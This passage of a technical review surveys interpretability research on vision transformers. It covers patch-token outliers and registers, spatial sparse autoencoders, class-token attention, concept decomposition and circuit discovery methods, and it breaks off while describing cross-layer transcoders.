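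To find out which tokens the model uses for order, they swapped tokens between two pictures. The first has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the second has them reversed. They replaced the red square's tokens in the first picture with the red square's tokens from the second, and did the same for blue. Each place kept its colour, but its tokens now came from the opposite side. If the squares' tokens contain the order that the model relies on, it should now answer "blue" when asked which colour is on the left.

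In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. When Cui and colleagues also swapped the surrounding strips of background, the answer changed to blue. This larger swap worked on the visual tokens entering the language model and on their hidden states up to layer 24. They found similar results with pictures of real objects and in four other vision-language models.

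The strips contain many more tokens than the squares, so this was also a much larger intervention. But the answer changed to the colour the hypothesis predicted, which general damage would not explain. The order the model relies on is therefore not stored in the objects' tokens alone. Labelling one token "red square" and another "blue square" would leave out information the model needs to identify which is on the left.

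Cui and colleagues also found a second, weaker source of order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 did change the answer. When the image network provides no order, the language model seems to compute its own and store it in the objects' tokens.

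### Autoencoders that take neighbours into account

If concepts extend over many patches, the training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder is unsuitable. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that summing a separate sparsity penalty for each token amounts to assuming that patches select their concepts independently. Shuffling the patch tokens of the car photograph, together with their codes, would not change the loss. The hidden states already contain context from attention, but the loss does not encourage neighbouring patches to have compatible codes. In practice, one concept may be split between several atoms, or an atom's map may have holes in the middle of an object.

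Their method, SPATIAL-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part $\mathbf{s}_i$, which it shares with its neighbours, and a local part $\mathbf{r}_i$ for details such as edges and small objects. For neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$, with weights $\omega_{ij}$, the loss includes the additional term

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left[\sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij}\left(\|\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{s}_j\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_j\|^2\right) + \kappa \sum_i \|\mathbf{r}_i\|^2\right]$$

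It penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part and rewards them in the local part, while the term with $\kappa$ limits that reward. For three patches in a row on a car door, the amounts $(1, 1, 1)$ of a "car" atom give a standard sparsity penalty of 3, and the amounts $(1, 0, 1)$ give 2. If both codes reconstructed the hidden states equally well, training a standard autoencoder would favour the second code, even though it leaves out the middle patch. In the smooth part, the differences between neighbours add a penalty of 0 to the first code and 2 to the second (before weighting), which can give the first code the lower total.

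Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with known concepts, using four types of autoencoder and 300 settings for each. SPATIAL-SAE beat the standard version in 96% of comparisons, averaged over three measures of concept recovery and the four types. It always reconstructed the data less well for three of the types and better for the fourth, JumpReLU. The test favoured the method because the synthetic concepts combined smooth regions with local spots, though they did not follow its assumptions exactly.

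On DINOv2 tokens from ADE20K photographs, they measured how well the best atom for each class detected that class, as a percentage of what a linear probe achieved. For TopK autoencoders, the score was 57.5% with the standard method and 65.4% with the new one. A language model that wasn't told which method had produced the atoms also rated the new ones higher. However, the new autoencoder reconstructed the tokens less accurately, mostly losing fine spatial detail. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the standard autoencoder's explained variance was 0.11 higher for slowly changing content and 0.37 higher for the finest detail.

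Mencattini and colleagues argue that this fine detail does not encode concepts. That may be true of "grass" or "ceiling", but Fel and colleagues found that the 50 atoms most important for segmentation with DINOv2 all followed the outlines of objects. SPATIAL-SAE may also fill in real holes in an atom's map, because it estimates the smooth part of a patch's code entirely from neighbouring patches. The map can therefore look more coherent than the hidden states are.

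*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) presents S²AE, which first groups an image's patches into regions based on how much they attend to each other and how close they are. Two penalties then encourage each region to use few atoms and each atom to be active in few regions. S²AE was trained on four layers of the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The average overlap between an atom's map and its best-matching region rose by about 6 percentage points. At layer 15, for example, it rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Explained variance stayed above 99%, and each token needed about 61 fewer atoms on average.

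S²AE thus lost almost no reconstruction accuracy, but it allowed up to 256 atoms per token and worked on a language model's layers, so DINOv2 might not give the same result. Liao and colleagues also measured the overlap using regions from the same grouping procedure as in training, so some improvement was to be expected.

When a picture contains two dogs and each forms its own region, the penalty on atoms that are active in several regions favours a separate atom for each dog over one that represents what they have in common. The penalty squares each atom's total activity over all regions. A single "dog" atom with an activity of 1 on both dogs therefore gives a penalty of $(1 + 1)^2 = 4$, whereas two atoms, each with an activity of 1 on one dog, give a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$.

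## Does a token's content belong to its place in the image?

A map that labels each image patch with its token's name is accurate only if the name describes something at that spot. The architecture guarantees this only at the input, before attention has moved any information between tokens. Suppose a readout gives the label "car" to a token in the sky above a parked car. The token may have picked up some context while still holding information about its own patch of sky. Or it may have lost that information and now hold facts about the whole image. Then the label reflects the car elsewhere in the photograph, not the content of that patch, and anyone who edits the token to change the sky will instead change information about the whole image.

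Tokens commonly carry information from outside their own patch. In ViT-B/32, the labelled object's class often ranks first for background tokens, and some vision-language models store the order of objects partly in the background around them. Tokens that lose information about their own patch are rarer, and researchers have studied them separately.

### Tokens that drop their own patch

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that the class token's attention maps in DINOv2 had bright spots on empty background, which the original DINO did not produce. The spots coincided with patch tokens that had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, with 40 blocks, most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers separated from the rest around block 15. They appeared only after a third of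 training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

To see where outliers arise, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the embedding step. Outliers appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as those in a stretch of plain sky. The researchers then trained linear probes on single tokens from the last layer.

| What the probe predicts from one token | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
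|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The pixel result is stronger than it first appears, because uniform patches should be the easiest to reconstruct. The classification results show that outliers hold information about the whole image, but their advantage over ordinary tokens depends on the task. A random ordinary token already gives the right ImageNet class about two times in three, perhaps because those photographs usually show one large object in its usual surroundings. Distinguishing types of aircraft requires details from several parts of the image, and outliers do much better on that task.

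Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim that these tokens store global information, but not that the models use them to process or retrieve it.

They gave the model somewhere else to put this information by adding registers, which are learned tokens that don't correspond to a patch and are discarded at the output. After training with registers, the large norms disappeared from the patch tokens in DINOv2, in a supervised classifier and in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, though they used four. With registers, a method that finds objects from patch features correctly located 55.4% of them on one dataset using DINOv2, up from 35.3%, but only 37.1% using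 OpenCLIP, down from 38.8%. Some later models keep the registers instead of discarding them. For example, *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange global information between the images of a sequence.

### A few neurons decide where outliers appear

Retraining a model with registers takes a lot of compute, and comparing two separately trained models does not explain how outliers arise. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside a model that was already trained, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They tracked the largest patch norm after every attention layer and every MLP on 1,000 ImageNet images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token's attention to the outlier patches rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently highly active on the outliers, and these neurons were active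 at every outlier position in an image.

To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues mark the set $O_i$ of outlier positions in each image $i$ (those with a norm above 75 in this model). For every neuron $n$ in the layers $\ell$ before outliers form, they then compute the average activation at those positions over $M$ images:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i, p)$$

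The ten neurons with the highest averages are the "register neurons". Moving an outlier takes two steps during a run:

1. For each register neuron, find its highest activation on any token and copy that value to the chosen token.
2. Set the neuron's activation to zero on all other tokens.

The large norm and the class token's attention then appear at the chosen position. Jiang and colleagues arranged outliers in the shape of a heart this way, whereas the same procedure with random neurons had little effect. They also appended a token of zeros and moved the outliers there, which creates a "test-time register" without training. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet did not change (71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14). In DINOv2-Large, a probe on the test-time register predicted the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, the same as for an original outlier. The class token gave 85.6%, and a token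 from the centre of the image gave 73.3%.

So where an outlier forms barely affects the model's answer, and its position is a poor guide to what it means. The outlier itself does matter. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere instead of moving their activations, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20%.

Another experiment tested what happens to the content of a patch that becomes an outlier. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word on an object changes the model's answer. For example, a sign reading "boat" on a car might make it classify the car as a boat. On about 1,000 such photographs, the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. Moving outliers onto the patches with the text reduced this to 7.5%, and painting over the text in the image reduced it to 7.6%. Turning a token into an outlier thus removes its patch from the computation about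 as thoroughly as covering the patch. Little information about the text can have spread to other tokens through attention in the first few layers.

This is the best evidence that an outlier's content doesn't belong to its place, because it comes from an intervention. The claim that outliers act as global memory is less secure. Jiang and colleagues report that the outliers' effect has to be present either in a token or as a bias in the attention layers. If a fixed bias can replace an outlier, the outlier may serve partly to absorb attention, since a head's softmax weights must add up to one even when no token contains information useful to that head. A token that only absorbed attention wouldn't need to contain any information about the image.

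The problem also occurs in vision-language models. In a version of LLaVA built on CLIP ViT-L/14, the language model attended to the visual tokens that came from outliers. Adding a test-time register to the image encoder removed these spots of attention and left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2. Anyone who labels LLaVA's visual tokens by position can therefore expect some of them to come from outliers.

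### What the class token reads in large models

Many explanations of vision transformers use the last layer's attention map, which shows how much weight the class token gives each patch. Attention rollout, which Chen and colleagues used to check their token names, also relies on attention weights. The maps make sense as explanations if the class token's final content is a weighted average of the patches' contents. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption and test it on DINOv2.

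In a model with registers, the last attention layer gives the class token

$$\mathbf{o}_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where the $a$ are attention weights and the $\mathbf{v}$ are values. A heatmap shows only the weights in the first sum. If the registers receive 90% of the attention and the patches share 10%, the map looks the same, once rescaled for display, as if the patches had received everything.

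Lappe and Giese measured the split in attention between patches and registers on photographs from COCO. The small and base models attended mostly to patches, and the large and giant models attended more to registers, although the giant model's attention varied widely from image to image. Since a token with a high attention weight could still contribute little, they also blocked the last layer's attention to either the registers or the patches. They compared the resulting class tokens with the normal ones using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two sets of vectors agree on which images are similar. In the small and base models, the class tokens computed from patches alone matched the normal ones almost perfectly. This match broke down as model size increased, and in the giant model the class tokens computed from registers alone were closer to normal. In the large and giant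 models, a classifier trained on the normal class tokens also did poorly when given the patch-only ones.

In one photograph, the content that the giant model's class token collected from the patches was nearly at right angles to the total content it collected, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092, even though the attention map was clean and looked easy to interpret. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large in every image.

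Like registers, the residual stream can keep the class token from drawing on the patches, because it carries the token's own earlier content forward. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, this earlier content dominated the last layer, and the class token was already close to its final state one layer earlier. In the three smaller models, the class token still changed sharply in the last layer.

These results concern only the last layer. Registers and class tokens start out the same for every image, so any information they hold about a particular image came from its patches earlier in the network. A giant model's last-layer attention map is therefore a poor guide to which patches mattered. Lappe and Giese found no such disconnect in the base model, which many interpretability studies use.

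They also help settle whether outliers contain anything specific to the image. According to their account, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann had concluded in 2024 that outliers are independent of the image, because outliers from different images are almost identical. The register with the largest norm in the giant model fits that description, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few enormous coordinates dominate that figure. The vectors $(100, 1, 0)$ and $(100, 0, 1)$ have a similarity of 0.9999, which drops to 0 without the first coordinate. The layer normalisation before attention shrinks the enormous coordinates, so a token can be almost identical across images and still give the next layer usable information about its own image in the small coordinates.

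### How far the pattern holds in other models

Darcet and colleagues mostly analysed one very large model. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on that model and several others. They found that a patch can receive a lot of attention without having a large norm, as in DINOv2-Large, so a bright spot on an attention map doesn't prove the token is an outlier. Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model has outliers either, since OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, while DINOv2-Base had none.

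The table shows how accurately a probe on a single token predicted the token's position and the image's ImageNet class. Swin and PVT are hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce the resolution of the token grid from stage to stage and have no class token.

| Model | Position: ordinary, high-norm | Class: ordinary, high-norm |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48%, 7.60% | 50.04%, 68.33% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05%, 19.18% | 55.61%, 57.00% |
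| DeiT3-M (supervised) | 7.53%, 7.05% | 69.18%, 78.96% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76%, 8.19% | 59.22%, 69.48% |
| Swin-S | 19.44%, 13.38% | 74.12%, 76.16% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84%, 100.00% | 69.29%, 63.54% |

The result for the giant DINOv2 replicates, more clearly than in the original. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, high-norm tokens are better than ordinary tokens for predicting the class and worse for reconstructing pixels, as expected. The position test hardly separates the two groups, because ordinary tokens in these models do badly too, with less than 8% accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute DINOv2's better scores to its training on hidden patches, which CLIP and supervised classifiers lack. The ordinary tokens of those models may still carry local content, because a token can represent a wheel without recording which square of the grid the wheel is in.

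The hierarchical models don't follow this pattern. In PVT-b2, high-norm tokens are worse than ordinary ones at predicting the class but predict position perfectly. The perfect score might only mean that the highest-norm token always occurs in the same position, which a probe could learn without using any spatial content in the token. Another weakness is that Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% in each model, so even a model without outliers has some. In DINOv2-S, for example, the feature maps show no outliers and the two groups of tokens hardly differ in class accuracy.

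They also tested whether registers add anything to the class token. Classifiers that combined the class token with the average patch token reached 85.07% in DINOv2-Base and 86.62% in DINOv2-Large. Adding all four registers changed these figures to 84.92% and 86.74%. The registers may well contain global information, but it gives a linear classifier nothing that the other tokens don't already provide.

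### Separating local from global content in CLIP

A single token can hold both local and global content, so labelling whole tokens as one or the other is crude. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, instead sorted the dictionary atoms of sparse autoencoders trained on the final patch tokens of three CLIP models. They enlarged each image by one patch in height and width, then took two crops, one shifted diagonally by one patch from the other. Patches in the overlap have the same pixels in both crops, and only their position embeddings and the strip at the edge differ.

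Outliers shifted to different pixels between crops. Ro and colleagues measured the average distance the class token's attention had to move to turn one crop's attention map into the other's. In CLIP-B/16, it was 5.4 patches for attention to outliers and 2.5 for attention to other tokens; in CLIP-L/14, it was 4.4 and 1.3. So whether a patch becomes an outlier depends on more than its content, as expected if the model uses some redundant patch but no particular one.

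For each atom $j$, they took the five images that activated it most and compared its activation maps $M_1$ and $M_2$ on the two crops:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\!\left(M_{1}^{(m)}, M_{2}^{(m)}\right)$$

CDS stands for Contextual Dependency Score, EMD (earth mover's distance) is the average distance just described, and $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap. In CLIP-B/16, atoms with a CDS above 0.14 count as global, meaning their maps moved by more than about 2.6 patches. Of the 24,576 atoms, 7,247 were global. Global atoms had an average activation of 83.45 on outliers and 1.66 on other tokens, while local atoms averaged 10.39 on outliers and 31.51 on other tokens.

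Ro and colleagues then subtracted one group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy: all atoms, no global, no local | Segmentation overlap: all atoms, no global, no local |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 74.82%, 75.54%, 64.86% | 25.87%, 26.02%, 11.65% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 80.82%, 81.28%, 78.30% | 26.66%, 26.44%, 13.89% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 80.69%, 82.11%, 82.89% | 24.89%, 24.00%, 15.48% |

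Removing the local atoms roughly halved the segmentation scores of the two smaller-input models and substantially lowered the third's, so these atoms describe what is where in the image. The classification results fit poorly with the idea that outliers are the model's global memory, because removing the global atoms, which are the most active on outliers, slightly improved accuracy in all three models. In CLIP-L/14-336px, however, removing the local atoms improved accuracy more, so the global atoms must also contain plenty of information about the class. The two groups probably hold redundant class information, with either sufficient for a linear probe.

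None of this shows what CLIP uses, because Ro and colleagues removed the atoms after the last block, too late to affect its answer. Their score also measures instability, which is not quite the same as global content. An atom that only marks tokens as outliers would change position whenever the outliers did, so it would score high without describing anything in the picture. The images that most strongly activate some of the global atoms do have little in common.

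### The claim that outliers hold texture

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, give a different account of outliers. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on registers and on high-norm patch tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, then used Gemma 3, a vision-language model, to describe the patches that activated each atom most. The atoms from registers matched objects and other high-level concepts, while those from high-norm tokens matched backgrounds and textures. Varma and colleagues conclude that outliers are a "texture sink" that keeps structural information away from the rest of the computation.

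Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active atoms in each group. The similarity between the model's original and altered representations fell by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm tokens. But switching off the five least active atoms in the registers lowered it by 47.05%, so the damage depends little on which concepts they removed, as they acknowledge. They also replaced whole registers with their average value. Replacing one made almost no difference, but replacing a second caused a sudden drop of about 0.50. They interpret the registers as a shared buffer with one register to spare.

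The larger problem is that Varma and colleagues used DINOv2-Small, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them only in DINOv2-Large and above. The top 2.37% of tokens by norm that Varma and colleagues selected were therefore probably ordinary tokens at the high end of the range, which would explain why removing their atoms had so little effect. The captions also describe the pixels of the patch, so if outliers arise on plain backgrounds, the captions will mention plain backgrounds whatever the tokens contain. This test does not refute the global account of outliers in large models, mainly because it used a small model.

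### Deleting patch concepts while the class token keeps its copy

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, show how global tokens can undermine an explanation that looks successful. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), has a language model propose 25 concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores every concept at every location in the image. These scores form a matrix $S$ with a row for each location and a column for each concept. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and learns one non-negative vector per concept, the columns of $W$, to reconstruct the network's hidden states $A$:

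$$A \approx S W^{\top}$$

For a new image, LAD holds $W$ fixed and estimates how much of each concept is present at each location. An insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the top concepts are added, and a deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed. On ResNet34, a convolutional network that averages all locations before making a prediction, LAD scored 0.97 for insertion and 0.90 for deletion.

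Akash and colleagues then applied LAD to the patch tokens of ViT-B/16 just before its last block, with 500 ImageNet classes. The insertion score was still 0.98, but the deletion score was 0.02. The model's prediction is computed from the class token, which kept its value from the original run, so removing the patches' concepts hardly affected the prediction. They conclude that the deletion score is not comparable with those of convolutional networks.

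The same reasoning undermines the insertion score. If the class token preserves the answer when the concepts are gone, adding them back can't have restored it. Even the 98% agreement between the answers before and after reconstruction may be weak evidence about the patch tokens.

The concept maps give an independent reason to doubt that a token's content belongs to its place in the image. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for "cold blooded" was active on the rock and water around a crocodile. Some concepts with a clear colour or texture stayed in place, including "yellow peel" on a banana. The same method usually located parts correctly on convolutional networks. The diffuse maps are consistent with patch tokens at this depth holding a good deal of context. Another possible explanation is that CLIP's scores at each location, which LAD starts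 from, are less suited to a transformer's tokens.

### What to check before naming a token by its place

The first step is to check the layer for outliers by plotting the norms of its patch tokens and looking for a separate group. Labeling a fixed percentage of tokens as outliers doesn't work, because it would label some even in models that have none. If there is a separate group, researchers should either leave those tokens out of any map of names or move the outliers to a test-time register and read the remaining tokens again.

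Shifting the crop by one patch is a quick second check. If a name moves to different pixels, it does not describe a place in the image. Even a name that stays on the same pixels may come from context, because a patch of grass named "zebra" can keep that name in both crops. To test for this, one can replace the patch's pixels and leave the rest of the image unchanged. If the token is still named "zebra" when its patch shows sand, the name came from something other than the patch's pixels.

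If a reading of a patch token is meant to explain the model's answer, the answer must also still depend on that token at that layer. One way to test this is to block the class token's attention to the patch tokens from that layer on and measure how much the output changes. If it barely changes, as the LAD result suggests for the last block of ViT-B/16, the test has to be run at an earlier layer, before the class token has collected the information used for the answer.

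## Do token concepts explain how the model reaches its answer?

A vision transformer produces its answer in one pass through its blocks, without producing written steps, so saying that it reasons can only mean that it computes intermediate results and uses them in later layers. If CLIP recognises a school bus by detecting yellow paint and wheels and then combining them, "yellow" and "wheels" are intermediate results. To establish that the model uses such concepts, one has to show that later layers would compute something different without them. Finding readable concepts in the middle layers isn't enough, because a token can hold information that the model never uses.

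### Attention between named tokens

Chen and colleagues take the token names in their photograph of vehicles as evidence that CLIP combines parts, such as "wheels and tires", into "a group of cars". An obvious way to support this conclusion is to check whether the token named for the whole attends to those named for the parts.

But an attention weight doesn't show what information one token receives from another, only how strongly the other token is weighted. Suppose hidden states have one coordinate for "wheel" and one for "bottom row of the picture", and a token at $(3, 1)$ is named "wheel". Another token attends to it with a weight of 0.9, through a head whose value map passes on only the second coordinate. Leaving normalisation aside, the head adds $0.9 \times (0, 1) = (0, 0.9)$ to the receiving token. An attention map would show a strong link to the "wheel" token, even though the head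 passed on none of its "wheel" coordinate.

The receiving token may also have had its content already. The residual stream carries earlier content forward, so a token named "a group of cars" could have represented cars several layers before it attended to any wheels. To test the link, one would have to change the wheel content of the attended token and see whether the cars token changes. Chen and colleagues replace tokens according to their names, but they look at the model's final answer, which doesn't show whether one named token contributed to another.

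Intermediate results are easier to identify when a task has a clearer structure. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects are the same or different. They often found a perceptual stage, in which the model extracts each object's features, followed by a relational stage, in which it compares the objects. The names given to the two objects' tokens could describe what the model compares, but they would not describe the comparison itself.

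### How researchers test a circuit

Most other evidence about intermediate results comes from circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour, such as recognising school buses. To find one, they represent the network as a graph whose nodes are either components (attention heads and MLPs) or concepts (usually dictionary atoms), and whose edges show which nodes influence which. They then estimate the strength of the edges or nodes, keep the strongest, and test whether what remains can produce the behaviour.

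A common test is faithfulness. Let $m$ be a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the score of the correct class. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the full graph, $\mathcal{C}$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit,

$$\text{faithfulness}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{G}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

To compute $m(\mathcal{C})$, researchers run the model with every node outside the circuit set to its average or median value. If the class score is 10 in the full model, 2 with all nodes ablated in this way and 8 with only the circuit left intact, the faithfulness is $(8-2)/(10-2) = 0.75$. A related measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. A low value is good because it means that the rest of the model recovers little of the class score without the circuit.

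Both measures assess only the output. A set of concepts can be sufficient for the answer even if the arrows drawn between them are wrong, so the arrows should be tested separately.

### Routes between heads and MLPs

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the connections a model needs to recognise one class. Their method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), treats attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph. An edge from $u$ to $v$ represents what $u$ adds to the residual stream and $v$ later reads from it. To keep the graph manageable, they give all heads in a block one shared input node. A direct count then gives about 2,000 edges for a Base model with 12 blocks of 12 heads.

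The method needs two versions of every image. One is the original photograph, say of a zebra. In the other, a segmentation model has cut out the zebra and an inpainting model has filled the gap with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ contributes on the original and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it contributes on the altered image, component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u} \left( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \right)$$

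where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. Vi-CD starts with all edges in the circuit and tries replacing them one at a time. If the replacement changes the class score by less than a set threshold, the edge stays out.

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues used 128 images that the model classified correctly. In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept almost perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients instead of testing them one by one, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. Circuits for similar classes also overlapped more, so the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers.

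The sparsity depends partly on how the test works. The inpainted image has the same background as the original, so edges outside the circuit still carry all the background information, and a zebra circuit doesn't have to carry information about the savanna. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But Vi-CD used this way also tends to miss a model's reliance on the background, and the remaining 10% of edges are not enough to classify the image on their own. The accuracy figure also covers only images of the target class, so a circuit that favoured "zebra" too readily could score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes, and report that the merged circuits can tell the two classes apart.

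They also looked for circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP. Removing the direction associated with the text along the circuit's edges cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Doing the same to an equal number of edges outside the circuit reduced the success rate only once the model's general performance was badly damaged. The intervention also worked when restricted to early layers, which suggests that information about the text already travels along specific routes there.

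Repeated searches for the same class find somewhat different circuits. The overlap between two runs (shared edges divided by all edges found in either) was typically 0.6 to 0.8. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 75 to 89 edges. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly redundant ways to recognise a class. Some of the variation probably comes from the search itself, since circuits became more consistent with more images. In both models they examined, edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This makes the circuits less useful for studying tokens, because only attention moves information from one token to another.

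Vi-CD gives good evidence about where information flows, but it does not identify any concepts. An edge from an attention head in block 3 to the MLP in block 7 could carry information about stripes, ears or both.

### Chains of concepts in the residual stream

The approach of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is to use concepts as the nodes. Kim and colleagues replace the hidden states at each layer with the atoms of the sparse autoencoders behind their catalogue, then connect atoms in neighbouring layers. Each layer also has an error node for whatever the autoencoder failed to copy. The importance of the edge from atom $u$ to a later atom $d$ is

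$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the atom's median activation and $m$ is the target class's score minus the average score of all classes. If "green" is 2 units above its median, each unit raises "Granny Smith" by 0.5, and each unit of "Granny Smith" raises the class score by 3, the edge's importance is $2 \times 0.5 \times 3 = 3$. This is an estimate of what an intervention would do, and it is exact only if the effects are linear.

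The search for a circuit runs backwards:

1. Select the $k$ atoms in the last layer that matter most for the class.
2. In the layer before, select the $k$ atoms with the strongest edges into those already selected.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

Earlier methods selected atoms by their total influence on all later atoms, including those outside the circuit. Kim and colleagues also corrected the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The next table gives the faithfulness of the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

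| Circuit | Supervised | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random atoms | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Atoms, earlier selection and uncorrected gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Atoms, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| The model's own neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

So a small number of atoms accounts for most of the class score, and atoms do this much better than neurons. The completeness test is less informative because removing random atoms already eliminated 78% to 90% of the effect, while removing the selected atoms eliminated more than 99% in all three models.

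Kim and colleagues also tested the arrows directly by ablating the circuit's atoms in one layer and measuring how much the activations of its atoms in later layers fell. The average drop was about 54% in each model, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. This test gives better evidence than faithfulness does for a chain of intermediate results, because it measures effects inside the network. But the large drop for random circuits shows that ablating almost any group of atoms disturbs later layers.

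In one example, a supervised ViT-B/16 classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. In layers 0 to 5, the circuit consists mainly of atoms for green. Atoms for round shapes appear in layer 6 and atoms for round fruits in layer 8. An atom that responds only to Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and remains until the final layer. In a second example, atoms for colour contrast feed an atom for lines, which feeds one for curves. Researchers had found the same order in an older convolutional network.

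Some edges in such a diagram don't represent a computation. Kim and colleagues found that atoms linked by strong edges often have very similar vectors, and they attribute this to the residual stream preserving features from one layer to the next. A chain of "green" atoms through six layers may therefore show only that the green feature was preserved. The steps where something new appears, such as the Granny Smith atom in layer 9, are more interesting, but the graph doesn't show whether attention or an MLP produced the new feature. Some steps also depend on content that nobody has named, which the graph represents as an error node. The circuit for an atom that detects the left side of objects includes one.

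### Reading connections from a transcoder's weights

A transcoder is built to imitate a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder copies its result. It takes the input of an MLP, turns it into a short list of active features, and predicts the MLP's output from that list. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, adapted a version called the cross-layer transcoder from language models to vision transformers. In this version, features found in one layer can help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

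$$\mathbf{u}^{\ell} = \phi\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{u}^{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the input to the MLP in layer $\ell$, $\hat{\mathbf{m}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output, and $\mathbf{u}^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations. The function $\phi$ sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. Chen, Li and Peng trained transcoders on patch tokens and class tokens, with a dictionary size of 6,144. They named features by looking at the images that activate them most.

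The weights of a trained transcoder do not change from image to image. This lets the researchers calculate how strongly feature $s$ could influence a later feature $t$ without running any images:

$$w_{s \to t} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell \in L_{st}} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \right\rangle$$

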